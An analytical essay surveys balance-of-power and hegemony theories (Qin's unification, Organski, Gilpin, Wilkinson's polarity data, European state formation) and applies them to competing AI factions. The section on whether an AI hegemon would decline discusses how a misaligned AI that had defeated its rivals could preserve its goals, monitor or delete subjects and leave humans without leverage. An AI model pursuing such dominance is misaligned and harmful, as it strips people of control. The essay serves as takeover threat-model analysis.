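Zhao was by now the only state with an army that could match Qin's. In 262 BC Qin cut off a northern province of Han, whose governor offered it to Zhao rather than surrender it to Qin. Zhao accepted, and Qin attacked. At Changping the Zhao commander Lian Po stayed behind his fortifications and held Qin off for about two years. Qin then bribed officials at the Zhao court to have him dismissed. His replacement, Zhao Kuo, went on the offensive in 260 BC, and Qin surrounded his army and forced it to surrender. Ancient historians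 wrote that Qin killed about 400,000 men. Many modern historians doubt the number, but Zhao never regained its former strength.

Qin went on to besiege Zhao's capital, but armies from Wei and Chu rescued the city in 257 BC. States could still form a coalition out of self-interest and fear, but Qin now held about half the territory in the system. Hui judges that the other six states combined were now weaker than Qin. Because they still won a victory in 247 BC, however, Hui thinks the outcome remained open until that alliance collapsed.

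In 236 BC Qin gave up gradual expansion for rapid conquest. The adviser Li Si had warned its king that the other states might recover and unite if Qin moved slowly. Qin combined its campaigns with large bribes and took Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. Each state fought essentially alone. Qin could turn the conquered states into prefectures and counties because they already had functioning bureaucracies, whereas the chief of Coosa had left his defeated rivals in place.

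### The contrast with Europe

Hui argues that the leading European contenders failed partly because they never built a state like Qin's. From the late fifteenth century, France and the Habsburg rulers of Spain and Austria fought for dominance using what Hui calls "self-weakening expedients."

| What the ruler needed | Qin | France and the Habsburgs |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscripts from its own population | Mercenaries hired through military contractors |
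| Money | Taxes collected by the state | Loans, and taxes collected by private contractors |
| Officials | Appointment by merit | Sale of offices to people who could pay |

These methods produced large armies quickly but made it hard to keep them in the field. Mercenaries mutinied when their pay was late. Lenders often demanded control of the crown's future revenues, which left less money for the next war. People who had bought offices kept part of the taxes they handled. Rulers could win battles but rarely had the means to hold and exploit what they captured, a result Hui describes as a balance of weaknesses.

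Reform became harder the longer rulers waited. Charles VII of France created a standing cavalry force in 1445 and raised taxes sharply, which might have started France on Qin's path. But he also continued to hire mercenaries and sell offices, and his successors relied on these easier methods when they invaded Italy in 1494. By the time the damage was clear, the crown could not take back the offices without compensating their owners.

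The French Revolution ended much of this. France introduced universal conscription, a national tax system and promotion by merit, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. But he relied on allies for about half of the 600,000 troops he assembled against Russia in 1812. Qin raised an army of the same size against Chu from its own population, although France alone may have had more people than all the Warring States together. When Napoleon's campaign failed, his allies could change sides. He also could not destroy defeated armies as Qin had, since he hoped to use them later. The French reforms were so new that they alarmed every other government, whereas Qin had looked like one more reforming state for decades.

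If Hui is right, Europe's balance lasted as long as it did partly because those who tried to overturn it were poorly organized. An AI faction whose members all have the same goals would not need to hire mercenaries or sell offices, but it might depend on humans for chips and electricity.

### Other explanations of Qin's success

Mountains protected Qin's heartland, and enemies from the east could approach through only a few passes. In 316 BC Qin also conquered the fertile Sichuan basin, which its main rivals could not easily reach. Hui points out that mountains and great rivers separated the Chinese states too, in answer to the broader claim that China was easier to conquer than Europe. Qin could still have had an advantage over the others. But it had held the same heartland when it was losing land to Wei, so its position cannot explain why it began to win after 356 BC. Geography probably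 made the reforms more valuable by giving Qin time to carry them out and a safe base for attacks.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin attributed unification to weapons that favored attackers. Hui finds it implausible that the swords and crossbows of ancient China favored conquest more than the artillery of early modern Europe. In any case, Qin's rivals had similar weapons.

Chance also mattered. Zhao might have kept Lian Po in command in 260 BC, and Wei might have ignored the rumor about its general in 247. But Qin could lose a war, withdraw behind its mountains and try again, while Han or Wei permanently lost land and soldiers with each defeat. Qin also used bribery so often that its success was hardly due to chance.

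The other states' late coordination explains much of Qin's success, but it worked together with Qin's reforms. The other states might have stopped Qin fairly easily around 300 BC, when it was one dangerous power among several. By the time most of them saw it as the main threat, they were weaker, and Qin was using what it had taken from them. If Qin had been unable to tax and conscript the people it conquered, the same delay would have harmed them much less.

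Two cases cannot show how much each of these factors mattered, because ancient China and early modern Europe differed in too many ways. Hui's theory is also hard to refute, since it includes forces for and against hegemony and allows either to prevail. Other cases could still contradict one of its claims, that contenders able to mobilize their own populations should conquer more, and keep more of what they conquer, than those that rely on hired soldiers and borrowed money. The Chinese case does show that a system can balance itself for centuries and then stop doing so.

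### The fall of Qin

The king who completed the conquests took the title of First Emperor and died in 210 BC. Rebellions broke out the next year, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC, fifteen years after unification. Hui argues that unification removed the danger of hostile coalitions, but expansion still required more and more resources. The emperor kept sending armies to new frontiers, and crushing taxes, military service and forced labor left many of his subjects with so little to lose that they were willing to risk rebellion.

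Some of the rebels revived the old kingdoms, but by 202 BC one of their leaders, Liu Bang, had defeated his main rival and founded the Han dynasty. The Han kept much of Qin's administration and lasted about four centuries, with one interruption. China split up several times after the Han fell, once for most of three centuries, but the idea that it should have one ruler survived, and each time contenders fought until one reunited it.

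## The view that dominance rises and declines in turn

Some theorists think that dominance in international politics usually rises and then declines, as it did when the Qin and Han dynasties each unified China and later lost it. They agree with Hui that one power can become dominant, and with Waltz that its dominance will not last. Waltz expects other states to arm and ally against the leader, but these theorists expect it to lose its position mainly because its costs rise and other states grow faster.

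### Organski's power transition theory

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He pictured states as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it, and everyone else further down. The dominant state and its friends have set the rules of trade and diplomacy to suit themselves. States that do well under these rules are *satisfied*, while those that would do better under different rules are *dissatisfied*, often because they grew strong only after others had divided up the benefits.

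Most dissatisfied states are too weak to challenge the dominant state, but growth can change that. States grow fastest while they industrialize, and they industrialize at different times, so a large country that starts late can overtake a smaller one that started early. Germany overtook Britain this way before 1914, without taking any territory from it. Organski thought war was most likely when a dissatisfied great power became nearly as strong as the dominant state, because it then had a real chance of winning. A satisfied power could overtake the dominant state peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain.

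Organski meant the theory only for the industrial age, as Kim (1992) notes in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*. Once every state had industrialized, sudden shifts in power would become less likely and the world would need a new theory. A technology that let some powers suddenly grow much faster than others, as AI might, would make Organski's theory relevant again.

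### Gilpin on why leaders decline

Organski's theory is mostly about the challenger. Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, also explains why the leader weakens. He argues that later gains cost a state more than early ones, so it expands until the marginal cost of expansion reaches the marginal benefit. After that, the cost of defending its position tends to rise faster than its ability to pay.

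Suppose each province an empire takes brings in 10 a year, and holding the first costs 4, the second 6, the third 8 and the fourth 10. The empire stops at four provinces, with revenue of 40, costs of 28 and a surplus of 12. If its revenue then grows by 1 percent a year and its costs by 3 percent, the surplus disappears in about 18 years, even if the empire never loses a battle.

Gilpin gives several reasons why the costs of dominance rise. The best weapons become more expensive, and rivals acquire them too. Allies contribute less than their share because they know the leader will defend the existing order in its own interest, a complaint Athens made about its allies against Persia. Consumption also rises, since ordinary people come to expect what only the rich used to have. Spending on defense and consumption leaves less for investment, which slows the growth needed to fund both.

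The Dutch Republic followed much of this pattern in the seventeenth century. It led Europe in industry and finance, but its enemies multiplied and it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes raised food prices, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive. Britain overtook the Republic, although the country did not become poor.

Gilpin also takes seriously the old idea that wealth corrupts. Rome eventually hired mercenaries to guard its frontiers. The historian Carlo Cipolla compared societies to families in which one generation makes a fortune, the next keeps it and the third wastes it.

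Some of these tendencies are better supported than others. Gilpin accepts that defense takes a smaller share of national income in the modern world than it used to, which weakens one of the main reasons for decline. He also accepts that societies can recover, as Britain did several times over three centuries. The theory is therefore little help in predicting when a leader will fall, and the time has varied widely, from about a hundred years for British global dominance to about a thousand for the Byzantine Empire.

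### Modelski and Thompson's long cycles

George Modelski and William Thompson proposed a much more regular pattern. In their account, one state has been the leading sea power in each cycle of roughly a century: Portugal in the sixteenth century, the Netherlands in the seventeenth, Britain in the eighteenth and again in the nineteenth, and the United States in the twentieth. Each came out of a long global war with a large lead in naval power. Its lead then shrank, challengers appeared, and another global war produced the next leader.

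Leadership here has a narrower meaning than ruling other states. According to Kim's summary, a state needs at least a tenth of the world's ocean-going naval strength even to count as a global power. This excludes Austria and Prussia, which were major powers on land.

The focus on navies also means that long cycles can coexist with Waltz's balances. In the wars against Louis XIV and Napoleon, coalitions stopped a land power from dominating Europe, as Waltz would expect, and Britain came out of both stronger at sea. But five cycles are too few to establish a regular period, and it is hard to say why the next one should also take a century.

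### Whether parity brings peace or war

Many balance-of-power theorists expect equality to keep the peace, since neither side can count on winning. Waltz thought a world with two roughly equal superpowers was the safest. Organski expected equality to make war more likely. When one side is clearly stronger, the weaker side does not dare attack and the stronger side can usually get what it wants without fighting, but as the gap closes, each side has a reason to fight.

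In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) finds the same idea in Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. Sparta led the Greek states and was content with the existing order, while Athens grew through trade and sea power. In this account, a system is stable when it has a clear hierarchy and an unchallenged leader, but uneven growth of power leads to a *hegemonic war*, which decides who will lead next. Gilpin thinks Waltz is still right about most wars, which start because states distrust each other and a dispute escalates.

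The two sides can also agree on more than it seems. Equal powers may live in peace if each already gets about as much as it could win by fighting. The risk of war arises when one power has grown but its share of territory or influence has not. Even then, if both can see the change coming, the leading power can avoid war by making concessions as the change happens.

A dangerous balance of power may still last, because great powers can fight repeatedly without any of them disappearing. But if AI factions tended to fight when they were about equally powerful, one of them would have more chances to eliminate the others.

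### The statistical evidence

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) by comparing pairs of leading states over periods of about twenty years, from the 1860s to 1975, using national output to measure power. Twenty of their cases involved the main contenders. In ten of these, one state was overtaking the other, and five of the ten led to war. None of the other ten did, including six in which the two states were roughly equal but neither was overtaking the other.

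This fits Organski's theory better than the idea that equality keeps the peace. But overtaking led to war only half the time, and those five cases came from fewer than five wars, because Germany's wars against several opponents count more than once.

Organski and Kugler also found a "phoenix factor": countries that lost major wars usually recovered within about twenty years to where they would have been without the war. This makes it harder for a contender to build each victory on the last. But Zhao never recovered from its defeat at Changping, because Qin killed its soldiers and kept taking its land, while the modern losers kept most of their people and skills.

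Kim extended the test back to the years 1648 to 1815 and added the strength that each side could expect from allies. Kim measured power by army size, population and navies, and weighted allies' help by how similar their alliances were. War was more likely when the two sides were close to equal. As the weaker side went from 15 percent of the stronger side's strength to equality, the estimated probability of war rose from about 0.62 to 0.96.

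These probabilities are less precise than they look. Kim's calculation uses only the term for equality, so both the probabilities and the difference between them would change with the values of the other variables. The cases are again pairs of states, ten of them from 1800 to 1815, and Kim warns that their decisions were not independent. The measure of power also does not directly include economic output.

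The result is also awkward for Waltz because he sees a balance returning when threatened states form an alliance that matches the strongest power, while Kim sees the conditions for a great war. Both could be right, since balances in Europe often returned through war.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject most of power transition theory. They find that no state in modern Europe or the wider international system was ever able for long to arrange the system to suit itself at the other major powers' expense. Transitions were rare, mostly peaceful, and seldom the result of differences in economic growth. Wars caused transitions, by ruining one of the powers, more often than transitions caused wars. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow finds that in a data set of wars since 1648, rising and dominant powers fought much more often for standing than for security or material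 gain. He thinks this counts against balance-of-power theory as well.

This dispute is partly about what counts as hegemony. Britain led at sea in the nineteenth century but could not give orders to Prussia or Russia. If that counts as hegemony, Modelski and Thompson can still be right about the cycle, but the leaders in it were fairly weak. The decline of such leaders is little evidence of what would happen to an AI that had disarmed all its rivals.

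### The United States and China

China looks like the challenger Organski had in mind, a very large country that industrialized late and grew quickly. Its economy has already overtaken America's without a war between them, by McCallion's figures, which adjust for price levels. The American economy was still larger in 2024 at market exchange rates, so whether the transition has happened depends on the measure. It is also unclear how dissatisfied China is. It became rich by trading under rules the United States did much to write, but it disputes American influence in East Asia and claims Taiwan.

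The political scientist Graham Allison popularized the comparison with Athens and Sparta as "Thucydides's Trap." He counted sixteen cases in the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* includes the long wars between France and the Habsburgs after 1519 among the twelve. Spain and Portugal avoided war, partly because both crowns accepted the pope's authority to settle their claims.

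The base rate of war depends heavily on which cases are counted, so this should not be read as a 75 percent chance of war. Defense One (2018) objects that some of the cases are not real transitions. Britain and France, for example, gave ground to Germany after World War II while the much stronger United States protected all three. By its count there has been only one peaceful change of hegemon, from Britain to the United States, and it is an open question whether nuclear weapons will make the next one safer. Lebow and Valentino, by contrast, call most transitions peaceful.

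In *Power transition in process*, Duan asks why dominant powers let challengers rise. They may not know which state to worry about, especially if the challenger is careful to accommodate them, and their dominance can make them complacent. An AI that monitored its rivals' hardware might notice a challenger sooner, and so be harder to overtake than the United States has been.

Past forecasts of decline have a mixed record. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy expected Japan and China to rise and the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union to decline. Nau judged that, apart from the one about Russia, these predictions had been poor because Kennedy overlooked how domestic reform could revive a country. China's later growth has supported Kennedy's forecast, though Japan's has not. In 1981, Gilpin suggested that the Soviet bloc had an advantage over capitalist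 countries because it could hold down consumption to pay for weapons and investment, but the Soviet Union collapsed ten years later.

### Whether an AI hegemon would decline

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider how long an AI-run order could last. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, would make it technically possible to preserve a complex set of goals and have an institution pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Their argument covers many possible goals, including ones humans would choose, and would apply equally to a misaligned AI that had gained dominance.

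Most of what ended past hegemonies would trouble such an AI less, though not always for the same reason.

Succession can end a ruler's dominance. Alexander the Great died in 323 BC without an adult heir, and his generals divided the empire. An AI need not age or die, and it can keep spare copies in many places. However, it might want to build a more capable successor, and would then have to make sure the new system shared its goals, a problem its own makers failed to solve. Unlike human rulers, who eventually have to hand over power, an AI with no rivals could wait until it was confident that the successor shared its goals.

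**Corruption.** Digital storage with error correction can preserve an AI's original state almost perfectly, so a third generation need not forget what the first one wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that later systems could consult restored copies of the original when they were unsure how to apply its goals. A restored copy would have to learn about a changed world before it could judge, and learning might change its values, but it could be reset after giving its answer.

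The citizens in Gilpin's account fight over shares of income, but copies with the same goals have no reason to. The Soviet case suggests some caution, because holding down consumption did not save an economy that had other problems.

**Overextension.** Much of what Gilpin calls the cost of protection comes from rivals that keep growing. A hegemon that absorbed or disarmed its rivals would avoid that part, but it would still have to pay to hold what it had taken. Qin fell partly because it kept expanding after it had won.

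Techniques can spread only to those who can use them. If no independent rival has chips and electricity, the leader's growth could slow without anyone overtaking it.

Qin's subjects rebelled when they had little left to lose. An AI ruler could monitor its subjects far more closely than any emperor could, and it could delete those that were AIs. Its own copies might be a more serious danger, if some of them developed different goals while out of contact.

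These arguments make permanence plausible without showing that it is likely. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Rot*, the economist Robin Hanson describes how many kinds of systems grow and improve, then decay. If complex software decays too, restoring an old copy may not help once everything around it has changed. The hegemon would then need to keep repairing or replacing itself without altering its goals.

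Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critique of the philosopher William MacAskill's book, singles out the lock-in paper's assumption that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. That assumes a lot about human governments. But an AI that had already defeated its rivals would not need their agreement, so the objection applies mainly to how an AI could reach that position.

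Hanson makes a related distinction in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Values might stop changing because an immortal power takes over and forbids change, or because long competition has made the fittest values common. Only the first requires a hegemon that can avoid decline. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important ever, but called it a weak point of that argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. Karnofsky described his own discussion as "pretty hand-wavy" and said it had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* later made a much fuller case, but nobody can test it against an institution of this kind.

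To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, a hegemon would need a yearly risk of collapse of no more than about one in 1.4 million. But humans could lose their leverage to a far less durable hegemon. One with a 1 percent yearly risk of collapse would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and a 0.1 percent risk would raise that chance to about 90 percent. Even if the hegemon later fell, there might be no humans left to benefit, or the factions that replaced it might have no use for them.

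## How often past state systems were balanced, and for how long

A few scholars have tested the three views by counting balances and hegemonies across many systems.

### Eight case studies outside modern Europe

The largest joint study of this question produced a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, and an article by Wohlforth and colleagues. Waltz had claimed that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate," so the editors looked beyond modern Europe. Two of their case studies deal with Rome. The others cover Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek city-states facing Persia, ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

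The editors call a system balanced if it has two or more great powers and none dominates. They call it hierarchical if one member dominates most of the system politically and militarily, even if some neighbors stay outside its control, as Parthia stayed outside Rome's.

They judge behavior separately from outcomes, because states might try to balance and fail. An alliance counts as balancing only if it aims to check a power that could dominate the whole system. Building up arms and copying the leader's methods also count if they serve the same purpose. A state that joins the strongest power against a troublesome neighbor is bandwagoning, although Walt might call this balancing against a threat.

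The cases in *The Balance of Power in World History* repeatedly ended in hegemony. The book's last chapter adds a data set covering most of known international history, and a reader's summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), reports that balancing played a role only about half of the time. Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that international systems have no general tendency toward balance.

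The case studies alone can't show how often past systems were balanced, because the editors deliberately left out modern Europe, the best-known example of a lasting balance. Hui also wrote the chapter on China and co-wrote the article, so the project is not independent of Hui's earlier list of systems that ended in domination. But Waltz's claim was about all systems, and a few clear failures are enough to refute a universal claim.

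### Why some balances gave way

Kaufman and colleagues emphasize *administrative capacity*, a ruler's ability to govern distant places and draw resources from them. In 1997 work on why international systems fragment or consolidate, Kaufman had argued that empires grow larger and more stable as rulers find better ways to run them. Faster communication also helps by letting rulers send messages and officials across more territory. Local identities make empires harder to hold together because people attached to them rebel more often. Rivals can copy a successful reform, but people who would lose money or rank by it often block it.

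Wilkinson follows Assyria's rise and setbacks decade by decade in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*. Assyria gradually improved its administration. Its kings had often plundered their neighbors or taken tribute, and the neighbors broke away when Assyria was weak. Shalmaneser III (reigned 858–824 BC) began turning tributary states into provinces. A century later, Tiglath-pileser III did this more systematically and moved rebellious populations around the empire, which made it harder for them to organize.

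New powers at the edge of a system can help preserve a balance. The historian Ludwig Dehio explained Europe's balance partly by the arrival of outsiders, above all Russia and the United States, which opposed whichever state was rising at the center. Kaufman and colleagues add that an expanding empire can create such opponents, because the tribes on its new borders have a reason to organize into states. Among AI factions, the newcomers would have to be newly trained systems, and a leading faction would have a motive to stop anyone from training them.

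Geography had no consistent effect in these cases. City-states flourished on the plains of Mesopotamia and in the mountains of Greece, and the Aegean hindered Persia's expansion while the Mediterranean made Rome's easier.

Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on balancing and agreed that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Nexon writes that a weak version of the theory might survive if it kept the pressures Waltz described but separated them from his predictions about outcomes. This weaker version couldn't be used to predict whether several AI factions would survive.

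The explanation from administrative capacity has a weakness too. Historians often judge how well an ancient empire governed by how much territory it conquered and how long it held that territory. Unless they have separate evidence, such as tax records, their explanation of conquest may be circular.

### Wilkinson's seven categories

Wilkinson reads the political history of a system and classifies it at regular intervals into one of seven categories. He counts systems with three great powers separately, so his "multipolar" means four or more. The percentages below are shares of all the classifications in each series.

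| Category | Meaning | Near East, 1500–700 BC | East Asia, 1025 BC–AD 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpolar | Many small states, no great power | 0% | 1.7% |
| Multipolar | Four or more great powers | 44.4% | 27.6% |
| Tripolar | Three great powers | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| Bipolar | Two great powers | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Unipolar | One great power, which many others resist or ignore | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Hegemonic | One great power, which the others follow while running their own internal affairs | 3.7% | 9.5% |
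| Empire | One state governs nearly the whole system | 0% | 10.3% |

The Near Eastern series has 81 codings, one every ten years. The main powers included Egypt, Assyria, Babylonia and Hatti, the Hittite kingdom in what is now Turkey. The system had three or more great powers in 63 percent of the codings and one dominant power in 30 percent. Egypt and Assyria sometimes seemed close to taking over the system, but neither did.

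Wilkinson prints the whole list, so the length of each arrangement can be calculated. If each coding stands for ten years, there were nine unbroken spells with three or more great powers. In order, they lasted about 60, 10, 20, 10, 80, 70, 170, 80 and 10 years, and averaged 57. The eight spells of dominance by one power lasted about 20, 10, 40, 10, 60, 60, 20 and 20 years, and averaged 30.

Seven of the nine balances gave way directly to one dominant power, and the other two to a pair. A balance that existed at one coding had about an 18 percent chance of ending by the next.

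### What ended dominance in the Near East

This system's outcomes look fairly close to what Waltz would expect, since every completed period of dominance lasted about 60 years or less. But Wilkinson finds that coalitions against the dominant power often formed late and always failed.

Thutmose III of Egypt defeated a coalition at Megiddo in the 1450s BC. In 849, 848 and 845 BC, a coalition of southern Syrian states led by Damascus resisted Shalmaneser III of Assyria. It dissolved after a new king seized power in Damascus, and Assyria then attacked the isolated city and devastated its territory. A revolt within the Assyrian dynasty, which broke out in 827, ended this period of Assyrian dominance. Egypt had earlier lost its dominance when its kings turned to internal affairs, and the Hittites had lost theirs to rebellions.

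Wilkinson also suggests that the system may have stayed divided because its strongest states, which relied on tribute and personal loyalty, were poor at building empires, rather than because their opponents were prudent. Hui explains the European balance in a similar way.

The Near Eastern evidence therefore supports Waltz's mechanism less well than it supports the view that dominance rises and declines. It is also only limited reassurance about AI. A dominant AI might avoid such rebellions, so how often balances ended may be a better guide to that case than how quickly they returned.

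Aissaoui (2026), in *A Regional International System or an International Society of States?*, argues from the region's own records that rulers practiced balancing in the second millennium BC, and calls the balance of power a political reality there. This is compatible with most of Wilkinson's findings, since rulers may have often balanced against one another without ever forming a coalition strong enough to overturn a dominant power.

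### How far to trust the durations

Each coding describes a single year, so a spell with only one coding could have lasted a few months or almost twenty years, and changes that began and ended between codings are missed. The evidence is also uneven, because much of it comes from the boasts of victorious kings and scholars still disagree about Egyptian dates. Wilkinson usually takes a short gap in a state's records to mean that the state was occupied with internal affairs, and a long gap to mean that it had collapsed. This is reasonable but could be wrong in particular cases.

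The series also cuts off spells at both ends. The first balance starts where the list starts, and Assyria was still dominant when the list ends in 700 BC, a stopping point Wilkinson calls arbitrary. Persia later conquered the whole region, taking Egypt in about 525 BC, and remained its leading power for roughly two centuries. Adding one Persian spell of 200 years would raise the average length of dominance from 30 years to nearly 50.

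### East Asia over almost three thousand years

Dominance was more common and lasted longer in East Asia, which Wilkinson coded at 116 dates, 25 years apart. Three or more great powers existed at 37 percent of these dates, and one power was dominant at 49 percent. The twelve spells with three or more great powers averaged about 90 years, and the two longest lasted about 250 years each. The fourteen spells of dominance averaged about 102 years, and the longest lasted about 275. Wilkinson coded no date after AD 1225 as having three or more great powers.

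These averages are not directly comparable with the Near Eastern ones, because longer intervals between observations miss more interruptions. For example, the series omits Qin's empire, which rose and fell between two observations.

Dropping every second coding from the Near Eastern list gives a rough estimate of this effect. The average balance then lasts 71 or 87 years, depending on which half is dropped, and the average spell of dominance lasts 40 years. Balances may therefore have lasted about equally long in the two regions. Dominance differed more clearly, lasting more than twice as long in East Asia.

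Better administration is a plausible reason, since later Chinese dynasties inherited much of Qin's system of government. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the longest period of dominance was under the early Zhou kings, who ruled through subordinate lords centuries before Qin's reforms.

Kaufman and colleagues count a system with two or more great powers as balanced. By this standard, East Asia was balanced at 57 of its 116 codings, dominated by one power at another 57, and without a great power at the remaining two. The Near East was balanced at 70 percent of its codings. Waltz's claim that systems generally tend toward balance fits the Near Eastern outcomes moderately well and the East Asian ones badly. Neither region's record fits the view that one power wins permanently. Dominance repeatedly rose and fell in both regions, but its length varied far too much for a regular cycle.

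### Systems with three great powers

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) describes an argument by Wagner that three powers should protect one another. If one of three equal powers seized another's resources, the third could never catch up, so it would have to help the victim. Motin, however, thinks three powers are more dangerous than two or many, because any two can combine to destroy the third, which has nobody else to turn to.

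Motin illustrates the choice of allies with three powers whose strengths are 9, 6 and 3. If two defeat the third and divide its strength, the results are as follows.

| Defeated power | Strength of the survivors |
|---|---|
| The weakest (3) | 11 and 7 |
| The middle one (6) | 13 and 5 |
| The strongest (9) | 12 and 6 |

The two weaker powers both do best by allying against the strongest. But in every row, one survivor ends up with more than 60 percent of the total. An alliance of the weaker powers preserves the balance only if it stops before destroying the strongest.

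Motin examines three systems that each had three great powers: the eastern Mediterranean under the heirs of Alexander's generals in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth century. He finds that these systems were especially prone to great wars. He also finds that the two weaker powers usually allied, and that when one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race for its territory. Motin has only three cases, and he studies how often great powers fought rather than how long the balance lasted. Each system did eventually fall to one conqueror, although the Mediterranean fell to an outsider, Rome.

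Wilkinson's lists are slightly more encouraging. Together they contain nine unbroken runs with exactly three great powers. Five ended when the number of great powers rose, four ended in dominance by one, and none led directly to a system of two.

The disagreement about what counts as a great power affects these figures. Motin counts a state as a great power if it could seriously weaken the strongest one in an all-out war. He objects that Wilkinson relies on how prominent states are in historical narratives, and that *After Polarity* (Kopalyan 2014), which builds on Wilkinson's work, also includes the power of ideas. Wilkinson codes China as unipolar in AD 225, 250 and 275, but Motin treats most of that period as the age of the Three Kingdoms. Recoding the first two dates as tripolar and the third as bipolar, since one kingdom had fallen by then, would make the average East Asian balance about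 94 years long and the average spell of dominance about 96.

### What better data would settle

A more reliable count would record the years when each spell began and ended, rather than snapshots. At least two people would independently code every system, using a definition of a great power fixed in advance. The count would include modern Europe and India along with the systems where hegemony is known to have been common. This would show whether the difference between the Near East and East Asia is real or comes from the method.

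Recording why each spell of dominance ended would also help. If coalitions usually brought down dominant powers elsewhere, the Near East would be an exception and Waltz's mechanism would look stronger. If civil wars and rebellions usually brought them down, balances would have returned for reasons that might not apply to AI.

To test how much administration matters, researchers would need to measure it before the conquests it is supposed to explain, for instance by how far tax collection reached or how fast official messages travelled. Wilkinson's two series contain only 21 spells of balance and 22 of dominance, too few to separate the effects of administration from those of geography, weapons and luck.

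## How Europe went from hundreds of polities to a few dozen states

Modern Europe, which neither of Wilkinson's lists covers, is the best-known case of competition reducing the number of competitors. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated in 1975 that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Competition eliminated about 19 of every 20 polities in those four centuries without leaving a single winner.

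### What counts as independent

The starting figure depends on how much independence a polity needs to count. In 1490 Germany alone had 69 free cities, besides its duchies and bishoprics, and most of these could use force only near their own capitals. They belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union under an elected emperor. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), which draws on Tilly, puts the number of European states at between 80 and 500 in 1490 and about 30 in 1890, so the decline could have been anywhere between 63 and 94 percent. *War Did Make States* (2023), by Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, gives Tilly's later estimate for 1500 as 200.

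Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017) replaced such estimates with maps of Europe's states from 1100 to 1790. Abramson counts a polity as a state if no foreign power occupies it, it can collect taxes, and it has its own executive. Lübeck qualifies from 1226, when it gained the right to levy taxes and tolls, although it still belonged to the Holy Roman Empire. The Wittelsbach family's lands count as one state when one member ruled them all, and as several when the family's branches divided them.

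By this definition Europe had 263 states in 1490 and still had 215 in 1790. Thingfinder (2022) quotes the historian David Reynolds, who puts the number at about 500 in 1800 and about 20 in 1900. The two counts use different definitions, but both imply that most of the decline came in the nineteenth century.

The number of states can also stay fairly steady despite a lot of turnover. Using similar maps, Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* finds that the average state with at least one city survived less than a century. New states replaced those that disappeared, and they often formed when heirs divided an inheritance. Two brothers split the county of Nassau along the river Lahn in 1255, and the northern half split into three after 1303. One of the three, Siegen, conquered the other two in 1328 and 1394.

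### War, taxes and administration

Tilly's explanation for the decline starts with the cost of war. Medieval kings fought cheaply because lords and towns supplied most of the soldiers and stone walls provided much of the defense. By the mid-fifteenth century, cannon could break those walls. French guns knocked down English strongholds in Normandy between 1450 and 1453, and rulers across Europe began needing artillery, better fortifications and larger armies.

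To pay for their wars, rulers had to tax their own populations and borrow from people with capital. Taxing required officials, records and courts, so rulers who wanted to win wars ended up building administrations. Tilly stresses that they did not set out to create national states. Polities that could not pay lost land to those that could, and the winners gained taxpayers for the next war. During the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), Sweden took so much from occupied Germany that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home.

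This is compatible with Hui's account of European rulers who weakened themselves, if the useful reforms came late. Tilly dates direct rule, in which officials govern people without relying on local lords, mostly to after the French Revolution.

Hendrik Spruyt thought war was only part of the explanation. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), he asked why territorial kingdoms outlasted city-states and leagues of trading towns, even though these were often rich and well armed. Kings with clear authority over a territory could standardize coinage and measures, which made trade cheaper. They could also make their subjects keep a treaty, so other rulers preferred to deal with them. Towns and princes elsewhere then copied the arrangement or joined a state that already had it.

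Leagues had trouble binding their members. The Hansa, a league of northern trading towns, could not compel all of them to join its war against Denmark in 1360, and the worst it could do to a town that refused to pay was expel it. In 1388 the Swabian League lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller army, partly because some forty town commissioners had to agree to its maneuvers. These examples also fit Tilly's argument, since poor organization weakened the leagues in war. A league of AI factions might do better if its members could inspect one another's code and enforce their promises automatically.

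### How polities disappeared

Conquest was the most obvious route. Spain's rulers took the Emirate of Granada in 1492, and Russia conquered the khanates of Kazan and Astrakhan in the 1550s.

Other polities disappeared when families joined their lands by marriage or inheritance, as the Habsburgs did with Bohemia. In *Beyond the Tilly Thesis: "Family Values" and State Formation in Latin Christendom* (2017), Gorski and Sharma consider this the main cause of the decline in the number of polities. In their view, rulers cared more about continuing the family line than about expanding their territory. Once families left everything to the eldest son instead of dividing their lands, marriages could combine those lands into ever larger holdings.

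Purchase was rarer and did not always prevent war. France bought Corsica from Genoa in 1768, but the Corsicans had been governing themselves, so France had to defeat them the next year.

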